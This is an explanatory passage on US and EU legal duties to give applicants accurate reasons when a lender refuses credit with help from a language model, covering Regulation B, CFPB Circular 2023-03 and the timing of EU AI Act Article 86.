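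A lender that must tell applicants why it refused them needs a faithful explanation, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision doesn't meet that requirement. Suppose a language model refuses an application and cites low income, but editing the application shows that changing the income makes no difference, while removing two recent defaults reverses the decision. A notice that copies the model's explanation would give the wrong reason. The lender can use such edits to list the factors that mattered, and it doesn't need to know how the network combined them.

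The commentary describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average for other applicants. A language model that reads an application and writes "refuse" produces no separate scores to compare. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but doesn't specify how a lender would show this for a language model. If a loan officer makes the final decision after the application passes an automated stage, the reasons have to come from the officer's review, not from the model's explanation.

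In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB applied the duty directly to AI and concluded that lenders can't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused the applicant. The agency has since marked the circular as archived, but the accuracy requirement is in the commentary and doesn't depend on the circular.

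Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person has the right to ask the deployer (the organisation that used the AI system) for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems which assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

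It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed part of the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027, while provisions that the regulation didn't postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A&O Shearman and DAC Beachcroft, in Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), both set out the new timetable without discussing Article 86.

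A system may still fall under these rules even if a person approves each decision. Kowalski reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. The Commission expects to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

Unlike the American Regulation B, Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the stated reasons to match the factors actually used, so courts may have to decide whether a plausible but false explanation can be "meaningful". It does require the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision, which the model can't report. A model that recommended refusing a loan has no record of whether the loan officer followed the recommendation, overruled it or never read it.

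A lender can meet both duties more safely by listing the reasons for a decision before using a language model to explain them. It can get the reasons from a scoring system with known factors or by testing how edits to the application change the decision, and add the officer's own record of the decision. A language model can then turn the list into a readable letter, which staff can check against the list.
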